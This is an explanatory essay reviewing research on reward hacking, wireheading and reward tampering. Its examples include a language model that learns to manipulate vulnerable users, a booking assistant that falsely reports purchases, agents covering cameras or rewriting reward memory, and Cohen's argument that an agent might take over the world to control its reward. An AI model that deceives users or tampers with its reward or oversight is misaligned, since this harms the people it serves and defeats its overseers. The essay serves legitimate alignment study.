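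Their most worrying result was that even when only 2% of the users with harmful wishes would reward encouragement, the model learned to pick them out from background details in the conversation. It encouraged those users and gave suitable advice to nearly everyone else. The details usually hinted that the users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without such hints. This training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

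Two attempts to prevent the harm had limited success. Adding safety examples achieved little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. In the second attempt, another language model removed harmful conversations before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This changes the judge, since a user who no longer wants a ticket has no reason to complain about a failed booking.

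Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful after the same kind of training. However, all the users were simulated, and training over conversations of up to ten steps did not make the behaviour much worse than training over one or two. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people. In that study, training on human feedback led models to mislead their evaluators on factual and coding questions.

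### Do recommender systems make people more predictable?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms already change people in this way. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), he argues that the best way for an algorithm to maximise clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable, because it can then show them items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from another line in the book, in which Russell describes the user's mind as the environment that the algorithm learns to modify.

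Russell is right only if recommendations change what people want, the change makes people easier to predict, and the algorithm has learned to cause that change because it brings more clicks. A recommender can change preferences without having learned to do so. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models a standard algorithm that treats users' tastes as fixed, even though in the model those tastes respond to its recommendations, so any shift in taste is a side effect.

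Simulations support the idea that an algorithm can score higher by changing people's preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which Russell co-wrote, compared simulated recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting preferences. In one set of runs, the recommender without the penalty scored 7.49 by the preferences its users had at the time, but −0.08 by the preferences they had started with. The recommender with the penalty scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. Both left the simulated users satisfied, but without the penalty, the recommendations had almost no value by the users' original preferences.

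The evidence from real platforms is weaker. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, examined Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 using a measure called Barrier-to-Exit. The measure uses a person's ratings to estimate their interest in a category of books, such as thrillers, and adds up that interest from a time when it is unusually high to a later time when it is unusually low. A larger total is meant to show that the person's preferences took more effort to change. Barrier-to-Exit rose significantly over the period, even after Rystrøm allowed for how many books people rated.

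The dataset covered about 15 million users, but the final analysis included only 50,626, because the measure could be calculated only for people who rated many books and whose preferences changed. Those left out because their preferences never changed may be the people the recommendations influenced most. Rystrøm also had no comparison group without recommendations, so something else, such as a growing choice of books, could explain the trend. By contrast, according to Rystrøm, an earlier study of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, found that users saw slightly less varied films over time, but that the narrowing was smaller among those who followed the recommendations.

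Better data might not resolve this either. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that it is hard to tell whether a recommender has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the recommender has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

Russell's hypothesis is plausible but unproven. The predicted effect appears in simulations, but the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond. The Amazon data are consistent with the hypothesis but also with other explanations, and they contain no information about what the algorithm had learned to do. A better test would randomly assign real users to recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they plan, and compare how predictable the users become.

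### Which changes are legitimate?

A ban on all changes would not work. Amodei and colleagues note that an agent penalised for any difference from the starting state would also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Designers could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but stopping is not always harmless, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

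One can also ask whether the agent still achieves the intended result or, following the definition of tampering by Everitt and colleagues, whether the conditions the designers assumed still hold. Everitt and colleagues apply this only to the reward process, but designers make assumptions about the task as well.

If a robot moves chairs to clean faster, the floor gets clean and the camera can still show any dirt. The robot therefore meets both criteria, unless the designers assumed that the chairs would stay put. If it instead pushes a sofa over the dirt, it fails both. A robot that breaks a vase while moving the chairs may still meet both if the designers thought only about dirt. Amodei and colleagues treat such damage as a separate problem, negative side effects.

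The robot that spills dirt in order to clean it up is harder to judge by results. At step 20 its floor is as clean as that of a robot that spills nothing, so its result is worse only if the designers also cared about the steps in between. It is easier to judge by the assumed conditions, because rewarding a robot for each piece of dirt it cleans up makes sense only if it does not supply the dirt itself.

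The two criteria can disagree about a programming agent that repairs a broken test. Suppose the agent earns reward when its sorting program passes every test, but one test expects the wrong order. If the agent corrects the expected answer, its reward measures the intended task more accurately, so the repair is good when judged by results. But if the designers assumed that the agent would leave the tests alone, the repair is tampering, just as deleting the test would be.

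Someone can judge the repair by its result only if they already know the right order, which the test was supposed to provide. A rule against editing tests is easier to enforce, but it blocks some good repairs. The agent could report the fault and let a person correct it, much as the agent on the rocks-and-diamonds grid should go to the user.

The designers of an agent may want it to change people's behavior. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of collisions. The designers hope that drivers will brake and make the system's predictions false. Krueger and colleagues also caution that removing an agent's incentive to change people's preferences is different from rewarding it for keeping those preferences fixed. An agent rewarded for fixed preferences would have a reason to stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument.

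Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants as systems that may be valuable mainly for their influence. Suppose a tutor is rewarded according to its pupils' ratings, and pupils who wanted easy exercises come to want harder ones. The tutor meets both criteria if its designers wanted the pupils to learn and expected their tastes to change as they learned. It would fail both if it flattered pupils until they gave high ratings to anything.

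In the formal model, however, the good tutor can have the same numbers as the system that converts Bob. The pupil dislikes the first hard exercise under the old preferences and welcomes the later exercises under the new ones. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story can be changed so that the influence seems desirable while the mathematics stays the same. Judging the tutor by the pupil's old preferences would rule out good teaching, while judging by the new ones could justify any influence that succeeded. Designers therefore need a standard that the tutor cannot change, such as an exam that someone else sets and marks, and they have to decide for themselves what it should reward.

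## Is altering the environment a form of wireheading?

A rat's reward cells normally respond to things like food, and a cleaning robot's score normally responds to dirt leaving the floor. The rat can bypass this by stepping on a pedal wired to its brain, and the robot can do so by hanging a cloth over its camera. The main reason to call the robot's trick a special case of wireheading is that in both cases the agent's own action breaks the link between the reward and what it should measure. The comparison isn't exact, because experimenters installed the rat's electrode, while the robot fetches the cloth without help. The robot is therefore the clearer example of an agent breaking the link by itself.

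Many changes to the environment are unrelated to wireheading. A cleaning robot that moves chairs to reach dirt changes the room but not how its reward is measured. The dispute is only about changes that raise observed reward without accomplishing the intended task. Whether these count as wireheading depends on the definition of the term and on where the agent ends and its environment begins.

### Where the agent ends

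If wireheading means any takeover of the measurement behind a reward, then covering the camera is one kind of wireheading and a robot editing its own memory is another. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* uses the word in roughly this way, to describe agents manipulating the apparatus that measures their reward.

If wireheading means altering one's own internals, the robot that edits its memory still wireheads, but a robot that hangs a cloth over a ceiling camera does not. Majha and colleagues begin with this meaning, describing wireheading as corrupting the agent's internal structure to get the maximum reward without achieving the designer's goal. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) likewise treated reward gaming and self-modification as separate problems in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments.

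If the agent is embedded in its environment, wireheading in the narrow sense is a special case of altering the environment, rather than the reverse. A robot's memory chips are objects in the world, so whenever it alters its own internals it also alters its environment, but most changes to the environment don't alter its internals. Sutton and Barto's textbook rule leads to a similar result even without embedding, because it treats the reward computation as part of the environment wherever the hardware is located.

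Whether altering the environment counts as wireheading can depend on which part of a program is called the agent. Some reinforcement-learning systems contain a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a policy optimiser, which searches for behaviour that does well in those predictions. The optimiser may find behaviour that exploits errors in the model, earning a high predicted reward but failing in the real environment. Everitt and colleagues argue that the whole system has no incentive to corrupt its beliefs, because it judges each plan by what it believes now. But if "the agent" means only the optimiser, the world model is part of its environment, and the optimiser may well have an incentive to exploit it. They expect this failure to be fairly harmless, since it usually makes the system ineffective.

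Another problem with defining wireheading by location is that rewriting the robot's reward memory would no longer count as wireheading if engineers moved that memory from its body to a separate computer. The robot would still gain the same reward and leave the same dirt on the floor. The broad definition avoids this problem, so it is more useful to a designer, but it still needs to specify what counts as the measurement.

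### Armstrong's barometers

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed such an account. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. He considers several things it might do:

- It rewrites its internal reward counter, or modifies the wire that feeds the counter.
- It threatens the people who decide what to put on that wire.
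- It takes control of all the world's barometers and sets them to show record high pressure.
- It builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air.
- It fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which raises the pressure everywhere.

Armstrong says all of these are clearly wireheading except the last, which he regards as a different failure. He defines wireheading relative to a goal, G, which the designers may never have stated. An AI wireheads if, "instead of moving towards G, it manipulates some narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure G but "will fail to do so after the agent's manipulation".

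The important word is "narrow". The counter, the wire, the people's statements, the barometers and the air just around them are all much smaller than the atmosphere, which the AI is supposed to change. Adding carbon dioxide changes the whole atmosphere, so the AI has done more than manipulate a measurement, even though this is a terrible way to meet a goal such as raising the pressure so that people enjoy better weather.

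Armstrong contrasts this with two other approaches. Some writers draw a causal diagram of one situation and define wireheading as a particular violation of it. He thinks this definition is correct but leaves out cases the diagram doesn't cover. Others define wireheading as any divergence between the true objective and a substitute, which he considers far too general. His own definition doesn't specify the channel in advance, so people have to look at a situation and ask whether some part of it can usefully count as a narrow measurement channel.

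A dome around the whole planet, with extra air inside, would not be wireheading. If small domes grow and merge until they cover the planet, the AI moves gradually from clear wireheading to something that clearly isn't, so Armstrong concludes that ambiguous cases must exist. One commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, because a small change in a goal can cause a sudden jump in the best policy. But if fifty barometers stood in one city, a single dome over the city might be cheaper than fifty small ones, and people would still have to decide whether to call it wireheading.

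Armstrong also separates wireheading from the wider problem of maximising a proxy instead of the real objective, which he calls a Goodhart curse. Wireheading is one kind of Goodhart curse, and teaching to the test is usually another. A school that drills its pupils for an exam is maximising a proxy, but teachers drill skills and have pupils memorise facts anyway. Except in extreme cases, the school hasn't taken control of a narrow channel. By the same reasoning, a school that altered the marks after the exam would have taken control of one.

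A harder case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2016 report by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei on an agent that got more reward by driving in a small circle, repeatedly hitting the same targets and crashing into other boats, than by racing. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, because the game offers little else to do and the agent has only found an unusual way to hit targets, which it is supposed to do. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent raised its score by circling in SimCity, a city-building game, because the score there should reflect taxes, population, amenities and much else, and circling is narrow by comparison.

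The same behaviour can therefore be wireheading for one designer and not for another or, as Armstrong puts it, wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If two AIs compete for the highest score and their designers don't care how they get it, the score is the goal, so seizing the scoring system achieves that goal and is not wireheading.

### Spilled dirt and changed users

The robot that drops dirt in order to pick it up again is much like the boat. If its whole job is to clean one room, it is only doing its ordinary work in a useless order, and Armstrong's reasoning about CoastRunners suggests that this isn't wireheading. But if a household robot is supposed to cook, tidy and look after a garden, and its designers use the removal count as a rough measure of all this work, then a robot that spends the day spilling and sweeping up dirt on a single tile looks more like the SimCity player.

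Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, separates the two exploits by name. In simulations, Metoyer gave an agent three needs, each a number h between 0 and 1, and rewarded it for reducing their total drive:

D(h) = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive starts at 0.75. Picking up a key relieves the need to grasp, which gives a reward of about 0.25 at the start if the other needs barely change. Some agents dropped the key and picked it up again as the need grew back, which Metoyer calls farming. In other runs, the agent also had an action that set all three needs to zero, which gives a reward of 0.75 at the start. Metoyer calls using this action wireheading. The same formula determines the reward for both exploits, so the size of the reward can't show whether an agent is farming or wireheading. They differ because picking up a key is an event in the simulated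 world that should affect the reward, while the reset directly changes the numbers used to calculate it.

Cases where an agent influences its users need to be classified differently, because a user may be the judge, the beneficiary or both. The booking assistant that falsely claimed to have bought a ticket corrupted one channel, the user's report of whether the task was done, and left the user without a ticket. This fits Armstrong's definition well and resembles his example of an AI that threatens people so that they change what they send over the wire.

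A system that converts Bob to conspiracy theories fits the definition of wireheading less easily. If the goal was to inform him by the standards he holds now, his later approval is a narrow channel that no longer measures how well he is informed. But if the goal was to give Bob a life he values, changing what he values alters a large part of the goal itself. That is closer to filling the atmosphere with carbon dioxide than to building a small dome. Applying the definition requires deciding what the goal is, which is itself in dispute when people's preferences change.

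### Gaming and tampering

Tom Everitt replied to Armstrong that he had moved away from the word "wireheading". He preferred to divide reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the process that computes its reward, and reward tampering, where the agent modifies that process. His work with colleagues also uses this division. He suggested that Armstrong's definition amounted to tampering with the measurement of a goal.

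According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent normally changes reality to match its objective, for instance by bringing diamonds to the goal area. They describe tampering as changing the objective to match reality instead, for instance by making every state count as a goal state.

Gaming exploits mistakes in the objective without changing it. CoastRunners is one of their examples. In another, an agent playing Road Runner, a game in which it flees a pursuer, died at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second level. They also describe an elevator, which they say may not be a real case, that games its penalty without altering how the penalty is computed. If the designers penalise only the time people spend waiting, the best policy is to pick people up quickly and never let them out. If they add travel time to the penalty, the elevator neglects the upper floors at busy times. Squaring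 the total produces sensible service.

Input tampering can fall on either side of this division. Everitt and colleagues list it as a kind of tampering, but also say it can be viewed as a special case of gaming, in which the agent exploits the reward function's inability to infer the true state. Both descriptions fit a robot that covers its camera with a cloth. The cloth changes the reward process if that process includes the camera's view. If the process is only the program, the cloth leaves it unchanged, and the robot has exploited the program's inability to distinguish a dark picture from a clean floor.

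Whether one real robot hand was wireheading depends on the definition used. The hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. Everitt and colleagues classify this as input tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives it as an example of reward hacking, which it contrasts with wireheading. Under Armstrong's definition, it would probably count as wireheading, since the hand interferes with a single camera view and leaves the object where it was.

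Under the formal test in the self-evaluation paper, a task action affects the observation only through the state of the world. This test doesn't settle cases like the cloth and the hand by itself. If the state includes the cloth, covering the camera counts as a task action, because the cloth affects the picture through the state. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by including in the state only the features that matter for the task. The hand is harder to leave out, because its position matters for grasping and also affects what the camera shows.

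Majha and colleagues face the same difficulty. They compare an embedded agent with a "dualistic" one, whose actions can affect only the state of the environment. They call an agent vulnerable to wireheading if access to its own parts would change which policies it chooses, and strongly vulnerable if it would choose none of the same policies. This definition avoids the question of how narrow a channel is, but they call the boundary between state and observation a difficult modelling choice. They loosely treat observations as the part of the world that directly affects the agent's sensors.

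They also conjecture that misalignment, meaning any divergence between an agent's goals and its designers' goals, is always either wireheading or specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, as when a student copies another student's homework. The conjecture is plausible for agents that maximise their reward, because if such an agent is misaligned, something must be wrong with either the reward function or the machinery around it.

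An agent that learns a goal other than the specified one seems able to alter its environment without satisfying its specification or taking over its measurement. A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a weather AI that, during training on air pressure, came to care about shielding the Earth from cosmic radiation, since thicker air blocks more of it. That AI might surround the planet with an iron shell, which needn't raise the air pressure or the reading of any barometer.

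*Clarifying wireheading terminology* uses "wireheading" even more narrowly, only for tampering with the reward signal as it enters the learning algorithm. Its human example is a drug that acts on the dopamine system, as opposed to virtual reality, which tampers with the inputs. It also notes that specification gaming can occur whether or not an agent is embedded, but only an embedded agent can tamper with its reward function or reward signal.

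The table applies these definitions to some of the cases above.

| Case | Armstrong | Everitt and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | *Clarifying wireheading terminology* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot writes the maximum into its reward memory | Wireheading | Reward-function tampering | Wireheading | Wireheading |
| Robot rewrites the reward program | Wireheading | Reward-function tampering | Wireheading | Reward-function tampering |
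| Robot covers the camera | Wireheading | Input tampering | Wireheading, if the cloth counts as a change to the observation | Input tampering |
| Robot spills dirt and removes it | Depends on how much else the robot should do | Reward gaming | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |
| Boat circles in CoastRunners | Probably not wireheading | Reward gaming | Specification gaming | Specification gaming |

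Other writers use the same terms differently. Opryshko and colleagues use both wireheading and reward tampering to mean the direct manipulation of reward channels. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) says reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward, and another version of the abstract calls this reward gaming. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a usage in which nobody can identify reward hacking from behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the model trained against. Two papers that seem to disagree about wireheading may therefore only be using different definitions.

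### Is the category useful?

One reader asked Armstrong why wireheading should be separated from other reward hacking, since the remedy for both is a reward that matches the real goals. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment research, raised a stronger doubt in the discussion of Armstrong's post. He called wireheading a fuzzy subset of specification gaming and thought it unlikely to be the only kind that could lead to catastrophe. He would be surprised if a remedy solved all of wireheading but not specification gaming, because he saw nothing a remedy could use that was both common to all wireheading and unique to it.

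Shah made an exception for narrower problems with clear features, such as reward tampering. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, for example, the unwanted path runs from an action through the reward function to a later reward. Researchers can therefore check whether a new design has removed that path without having to decide whether the agent was wireheading.

In an example from Everitt and colleagues, basing reward on the agent's beliefs stops it from gaining by covering a camera but doesn't help against other kinds of gaming. A cleaning robot that gets a reward for each piece of dirt it believes it has removed still has a reason to spill some. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* argues more generally that the solutions "differ fundamentally", because preventing reward hacking requires a better specification, while preventing wireheading requires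 a system in which agents cannot control their reward signals.

These replies show that preventing tampering with a named part is a well-defined problem, though not that one remedy covers everything Armstrong calls wireheading. Basing the weather AI's reward on its beliefs about the whole atmosphere could remove its reason to build the small domes, but this wouldn't help if people decided the reward and the AI could threaten them.

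A commenter on *Clarifying wireheading terminology* proposed a single remedy for tampering with the inputs, the reward function and the signal. The agent would judge its plans by its current model of what is valuable, so a plan to break a camera would be rated poorly because less rubbish would get picked up. Another commenter answered that this depends on what the model rates highly. A model that has learned to predict rewards accurately will also predict the large rewards that follow tampering, and so may rate tampering highly. Shah's doubt about the whole category therefore remains, although designers can still work on its parts.

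Metoyer's simulations include an action that resets the agent's needs. On a task called DoorKey, in which the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 71 of 80 training runs succeeded without this action and 2 of 80 succeeded with it. In one version of the task, a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset restored success in every run. Metoyer could set that penalty because the reset was a single known action. Penalizing wireheading in general would require someone to list the actions that count as wireheading.

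## The argument that a reward-maximising agent will do this, and the objections

Whatever people call it, an agent will tamper with its reward process only under certain conditions. The argument that capable agents will do so has four premises:

1. The agent selects its actions for the observed reward they bring.
2. At least one action open to the agent raises observed reward by changing the reward process.
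3. The agent can discover this action and what it does.
4. After all costs, the action brings more observed reward than honest work.

An agent that meets all four conditions will tamper, because tampering is its best action. If one condition fails, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, the cleaning robot gains by covering its camera if the cloth is four steps away, but not if it is five. Engineers can study the available actions and what each one requires by examining the machine and its surroundings. Researchers disagree most about whether training has produced an agent that selects its actions for reward at all.

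### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out what happens when tampering is as easy as possible. Their agents are versions of AIXI, the theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Between the agent and the rest of the world they placed a "delusion box", which can replace anything the agent is about to observe. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and also a program, d_t, for the box to run:

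o_t = d_t(oᵉ_t)

Here oᵉ_t is what the world produces and o_t is what the agent observes. At the start the program changes nothing.

The reward is part of the observation and lies between 0 and 1, so a program that overwrites it with 1 gives the agent the maximum reward at every step. But the agent has to learn about its environment and may not be sure that there is a box. Let p be the agent's probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest behaviour if the box does exist.

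Trying to use the box brings at least p × 1 per step, since the reward is 1 if the box exists and cannot fall below 0 if it doesn't. Leaving the box alone brings at most p × r̄ + (1 − p) × 1, since honest behaviour cannot earn more than 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

p > p r̄ + (1 − p)

which rearranges to

p > 1/(2 − r̄)

This is an upper limit on how sure the agent needs to be, because the derivation assumes the worst case for the box and the best case for honest work. If honest work instead earns r̄ whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt to use the box earns 0, the agent switches as soon as p exceeds r̄. The table gives both thresholds.

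| Average honest reward, r̄ | Upper limit, 1/(2 − r̄) | Threshold if honest work always earns r̄ and failed attempts earn 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

An agent that does badly at its task will therefore seek out the box even if it probably doesn't exist, while one that does well will do so only if it is nearly certain that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for p to be as high as necessary, so the derivation doesn't explain how the agent comes to believe in the box.

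### Four agents, and why one abstains

Ring and Orseau compared four agents that maximise different things:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward. It has the box set the reward to 1 and pass on everything else, so it can still see the world.
- The goal-seeking agent succeeds once its observations match a goal, and each step of delay halves the value of success. It has the box produce the shortest series of observations that matches. If the fake series takes three steps and honest success takes ten, it will use the box once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%.
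- The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. It has the box output something easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many as possible of the environments it might be in. It does not keep using the box.

The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box because it would learn nothing from it. The agent writes the fake observations itself, so they would look the same in every possible world that contains a box, and only real observations can help it tell those worlds apart. The other three agents can reach their maximum with observations whose content they choose, so real ones have no advantage for them.

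Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, but this goes well beyond their result. Such an agent behaves as designed, but it would clean a room only if cleaning taught it something. Their argument also covers only the optimal agent, which already knows its environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

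In this first model, nothing can happen to the agent while it uses the box. In a second model, the agent's program sits in the world, where other things can overwrite it. Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, which scores 1 at each step if its program is unchanged and 0 otherwise. They then consider a case where the world can leave the reinforcement-learning agent's program alone or replace it with a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0.

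The reinforcement-learning agent sets the box to 1 and receives a reward of 1 while its program is intact, and receives 0 after its program is replaced. The survival agent is scored the same way and looks equally far ahead, so the same actions are best for both. Because the box supplies the reward, the reinforcement-learning agent's other actions matter only if they affect whether its program survives.

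The equivalence is exact only in this special case, and only for optimal agents. Ring and Orseau argue that it should hold more widely, but they present their results as "statements" with arguments rather than as theorems. In this case, the agent also keeps receiving true information about the world, which it needs to avoid danger. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose that information because they must replace their observations. They might first make themselves safe, for example by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, before using the box.

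### How far ahead the agent must look

The delusion box costs nothing and works at once, whereas real tampering usually takes preparation. As an illustration, suppose honest work pays 1 per step, while tampering takes k unpaid steps and then pays 10 per step for ever. With discount factor γ, honest work is worth 1/(1 − γ) and tampering is worth 10γ^k/(1 − γ). Tampering pays when

10γ^k > 1, or γ > 10^(−1/k)

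For k = 20, the threshold for γ is about 0.89. At γ = 0.9, tampering is worth about 12.2 and honest work 10, while at γ = 0.85 they are worth about 2.6 and 6.7. The threshold falls to 0.63 if tampering takes five steps and rises to 0.98 if it takes a hundred. An agent with γ = 0.9 will accept up to 21 steps without reward in order to tamper, and one with γ = 0.99 will accept up to 229.

Tampering may also fail. Suppose it succeeds with probability q, and otherwise people stop the agent before it receives any tampered reward, and it then gets nothing. The condition becomes 10qγ^k > 1. At q = 0.5 and k = 20, the discount factor must exceed 0.92. At q = 0.1 or below, tampering has a lower expected return than not tampering for any discount factor below 1.

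Ending the task after a fixed number of steps has a similar effect. Without discounting, an agent that needs 20 steps to tamper gains from doing so only if the episode lasts at least 23 steps. These calculations assume that the agent maximises exactly the return its designers specified, but Krueger and colleagues found learners that gave up immediate reward for later reward even with γ = 0. A low discount factor is therefore weaker protection than the formula suggests.

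### Cohen's box and camera

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" in *AI Magazine*. They describe how the agent would discover that it can tamper, a step that Ring and Orseau took for granted. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

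In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The number is always right, so the designers don't have to work out how to measure a good world. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will learn to make the world better.

Two hypotheses about reward fit the agent's past experience equally well. The "distal" hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the "proximal" hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. They predict the same reward as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera.

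The agent can test the distal and proximal hypotheses with a sheet of paper. Suppose the box shows 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet marked 1 in front of the camera. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal one predicts 1. The reward is 1, because the agent's program receives whatever the camera sends. The agent then drops the distal hypothesis and selects actions that control what the camera sees.

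Cohen's first assumption behind this argument is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns reward in each new game, test the guess and then act on it. The assumption is weaker for the many jobs that are unlike this. Cohen accepts that a policy could perform some narrow tasks well without working out what it needs to achieve as it goes along.

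The second assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it thinks one hypothesis is a billion times likelier than the other and cares only about the next five rewards, it has no good reason to run a test. But suppose it gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 1%, gets 0.4 per step without tampering and could get 1 by controlling the camera. Over 1,000 steps, knowing the truth would raise its expected reward by about 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 6, while spending one step on the test would lose it at most 1. The assumption is least likely to hold when designers deliberately build an agent to violate it. Cohen says he has designed such an agent, although he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

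His third assumption is that the agent does not start out assigning the distal hypothesis a much higher probability than the proximal one. Whether this holds depends heavily on the setting, and Cohen says the assumption would probably be false for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a planet, a computer on it and a simulated game inside the computer. But if an agent's work already requires it to model cameras and computers, the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

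An interviewer suggested putting paper in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the proximal hypothesis can be modified to fit this correction. If people press a button to mark a reward as wrong, the hypothesis becomes "reward is what the camera sees, unless someone has pressed the button". Each exception makes the hypothesis more complicated, and he would like researchers to find out whether enough exceptions could lead an agent to disregard it.

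The fourth assumption is that the test takes few resources. A test with a sheet of paper takes almost none, but a chess program that can choose only among about twenty moves has no obvious way to run a comparable test.

The fifth assumption is that the agent can gain lasting control over the number the camera sees. Cohen says the best way to do this would be to take over the world and direct all available resources to the purpose. This assumption seems the weakest part of any argument about present machines. An agent with few ways to act on the world may have no way to gain such control, and even if it has one, it would have to succeed while people tried to stop it.

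### Does training produce agents that pursue reward?

Cohen's agent pursues whatever it finds its reward to be, but the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is unlikely to become a trained agent's main aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

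In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. These methods adjust a neural network to make well-rewarded actions more likely, without teaching it a separate model of what its actions lead to. Turner proposes replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater", since the function of reward is to change the network.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever the agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those that recognise trash and those that move the arm toward it. Later the agent learns what the button does. Turner questions why the agent would press it, since training has strengthened computations about trash and none about the button. If the agent can also foresee that pressing the button would turn it into a button-presser that leaves trash lying around, it has a reason to avoid the button.

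Training can select for high reward without producing agents that aim for it. Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people don't make genetic fitness their goal. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever always comes with it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object it meets in training, then training favours reaching the goal, or reaching red objects, as strongly as it favours pursuing reward.

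There are proofs that certain learning algorithms eventually reach the reward-maximising policy. Turner thinks these proofs don't apply to agents in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

His argument is weaker for an agent that has already tampered. He grants that if an agent hits the button by accident early in training, training will make it more likely to do so again. His remedy is to keep the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. That is sensible advice, but in giving it he concedes that training can produce tampering. The simulated arm that Opryshko and colleagues trained found its hidden button by accident.

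A small illustrative model shows how much depends on whether the agent ever tries. Let π be the probability that an agent tampers for a reward of 10 instead of working honestly for 1, and let one adjustable number θ set this probability through the logistic function, π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A policy gradient method then changes θ, on average, at a rate proportional to

π(1 − π)(10 − 1)

If π is 0, training never reinforces tampering, as Turner expects. If π is 0.001, the rate is about 0.009, and at 0.5 it is 2.25, about 250 times as fast. So tampering can grow from a rare accident into a habit even if the agent never represents reward. Such an agent may press one button and leave the rest of its reward process alone. It would hardly be the general reward optimizer Turner has in mind, but it would still press the button constantly.

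Training can also favour the pursuit of reward before any tampering has occurred. Turner's example of the red object assumes that reward and goal always coincide, but real graders make mistakes. If a grader sometimes passes bad work and fails good work, a network that works out what the grader will accept earns more reward than one that works out how to do the task well, so training favours the first. Still, the network might learn only tricks that work on that grader, without aiming to get reward by any means.

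An objection that covers only model-free methods leaves out many agents. A planner that uses a model of the world to predict observed reward, and picks the plan with the highest predicted total, satisfies the premise by construction. Turner accepts this for AIXI, which he calls "explicitly a reward-maximizer", but says he knows of no real-world training that leads toward AIXI. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms.

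Even an agent that plans may not tamper, though. Many practical planners look only a few steps ahead and then use a learned estimate of how good the resulting situation is. That estimate comes from past rewards, so if the planner has never tampered, it may not give the opportunity to tamper a high value. In the maze simulations where planners headed for the blue tile, their model already predicted what the tile would do.

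Language models raise a different difficulty for Turner's argument. His trash-collecting agent learns about trash first, and about reward only after its aims have formed. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its reinforcement learning begins. Early in reinforcement learning, it may therefore sometimes reason about what will score well, and training can reinforce that reasoning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case.

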